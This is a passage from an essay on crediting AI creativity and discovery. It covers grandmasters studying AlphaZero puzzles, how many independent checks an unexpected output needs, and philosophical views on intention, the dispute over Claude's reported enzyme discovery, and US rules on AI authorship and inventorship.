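The human students were four grandmasters who had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

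| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 with this mix of rises and falls. Even at 0.32, the gain would be about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't due to chance.

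It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may only have prompted them to look for stranger moves. The program in step 3 was compared with another copy that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved less. The grandmasters had no such control group, though a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so a larger improvement could mean that the concepts were easier or that the grandmaster learned faster.

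One of the puzzles shows what a usable explanation might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, matters several moves later when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then better because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed, and would have a lost position if the pawn had not moved.

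That explains one position, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common, and that their descriptions may not fully capture it. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from 0 of 4 puzzles correct to 2 of 4. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the experiment also measured how foreseeable AlphaZero's moves were to the players. On average, the players got better at predicting a program that had surprised them, which is much like the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

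### How strict to be

The right amount of checking depends on what happens if the output turns out to be bad. Someone should act on an unexpected output only if

probability that it is good > harm if bad ÷ (harm if bad + benefit if good)

Suppose 2% of unusual proposals are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A proposal that passes one check has a 16% chance of being good. If the checks' errors are independent, that chance rises to 62% for a proposal that passes two checks, 94% for three, and about 99.3% for four.

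If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50% and two checks are enough. If the harm is ten times as large, the threshold is 91% and the proposal needs three checks. At a hundred times, it needs four. If the worst outcome is a bad line of verse that somebody deletes, no advance check is needed. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent, so running the same AI judge four times would not count as four checks.

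Explanations also matter more when the stakes are high, because testing alone soon becomes impractical. 300 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Being equally confident that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 such tests. An engineer who understands why a new valve works can sometimes rule out a kind of failure without waiting for it to happen.

A reward usually needs stricter conditions than a score, because a mistaken reward can affect many later answers. Recognition can be strict about novelty and lenient about usefulness, because a mistaken claim to be first deprives someone else of credit even if nobody uses the discovery.

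### Does the maker have to mean it?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether credit for creativity should depend on the product alone. Tutone and colleagues note that whether language models count as creative depends on the definition. The models' outputs can arguably be as creative as people's if only observable qualities such as originality and value count, but not if the process, the maker and the surroundings count too. The researchers suggest judging creativity on several levels instead of giving a yes or no.

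Gaut thinks creative making requires "flair", which excludes pure accident and mechanical search, so a person who trips and spills paint in a beautiful pattern hasn't painted creatively. Simon Colton, a computer scientist who built a program called The Painting Fool, proposed in 2008 that software should show skill, appreciation and imagination before people call it creative. Appreciation means the program can assess what it has made, so a system that prints everything it generates would fail, however good some of it was.

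Runco, who co-wrote the standard definition, argued in 2023 that AI has only "artificial creativity" because it lacks authenticity and intention. His argument adds requirements that the standard definition doesn't mention. Franceschelli and Musolesi, two of Tutone's co-authors, have separately argued that language models can make valuable things but lack the motivation and self-awareness that a view of creativity centred on the maker would require.

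The product view seems right for evaluation scores, and judges can apply it without knowing who the author is. Recognition is harder to separate from the process because it is a kind of praise for an achievement. For example, a lottery winner gets the money but isn't praised for choosing the numbers.

An AI system could still earn recognition. The model that wrote the watch line didn't select it, and the person who noticed it supplied the appreciation. AlphaGo, by contrast, rejected many other moves because it rated them as worse, which looks like appreciation in Colton's sense even if the program felt nothing. Runco would probably say that it still had no intention of its own. The disagreement is then about whether a player that selects a move in order to win must also care about winning, and more data about the move wouldn't settle it.

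### Who found the enzymes?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign credit even when everyone agrees on what the output was. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look.

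The enzymes were reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of the genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART and said its scientists only gave the initial instructions and ran the lab experiments.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group knew about the repeats more than a year before the announcement. The group hadn't published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with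 Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

Whether the finding is new depends on what it is compared with. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the reverse transcriptase itself and claimed only the pattern beside it. That pattern may well be new to the published literature, but it wasn't new to everyone in the field. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told reporters that he and others had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. A 2023 patent filing that lists Mestre as a co-inventor also covers the enzymes, so a journal search alone could miss some of the earlier work.

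It is unclear whether the discovery was new to Claude. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* carries CNN interviews in which Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it more likely that the search involved more human knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The agents started from five example enzymes, and Anthropic hadn't published the exact prompts. If the examples or instructions pointed towards this family of viruses, the agents had less to discover.

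Anthropic could make the question easier to answer by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything about the repeats. If that model flagged the same pattern, his data would no longer be needed to explain the result. A failure would be weaker evidence, because an older model might be worse at biology, and even a good search may succeed only some of the time.

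The finding's value is also unverified. Nobody has established what ART does, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. On present evidence, Mestre's group has a good claim to finding the system first, and Anthropic has a good claim to announcing the repeats first. How much recognition Claude deserves depends on information Anthropic hasn't released. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to think twice before giving these tools unpublished results.

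### Authors and inventors in US law

American law reserves both titles for people. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, because copyright requires a human author. Two months earlier, the US Copyright Office had said that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to be the authors of the result. A person can still own what they add, such as edits or an original arrangement of AI-generated parts. Whoever found the watch line would probably have no copyright in it, because the Office doesn't consider picking one output from many to be authorship, and copyright rarely protects such a short phrase.

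Another federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the inventor on a patent must be human. In guidance from November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as tools and asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete, working thing in mind. The more of that idea a model supplied, the harder it is for anyone to qualify as the inventor. A company therefore has a reason to emphasise its scientists' contribution in a patent application and its model's contribution in a press release.
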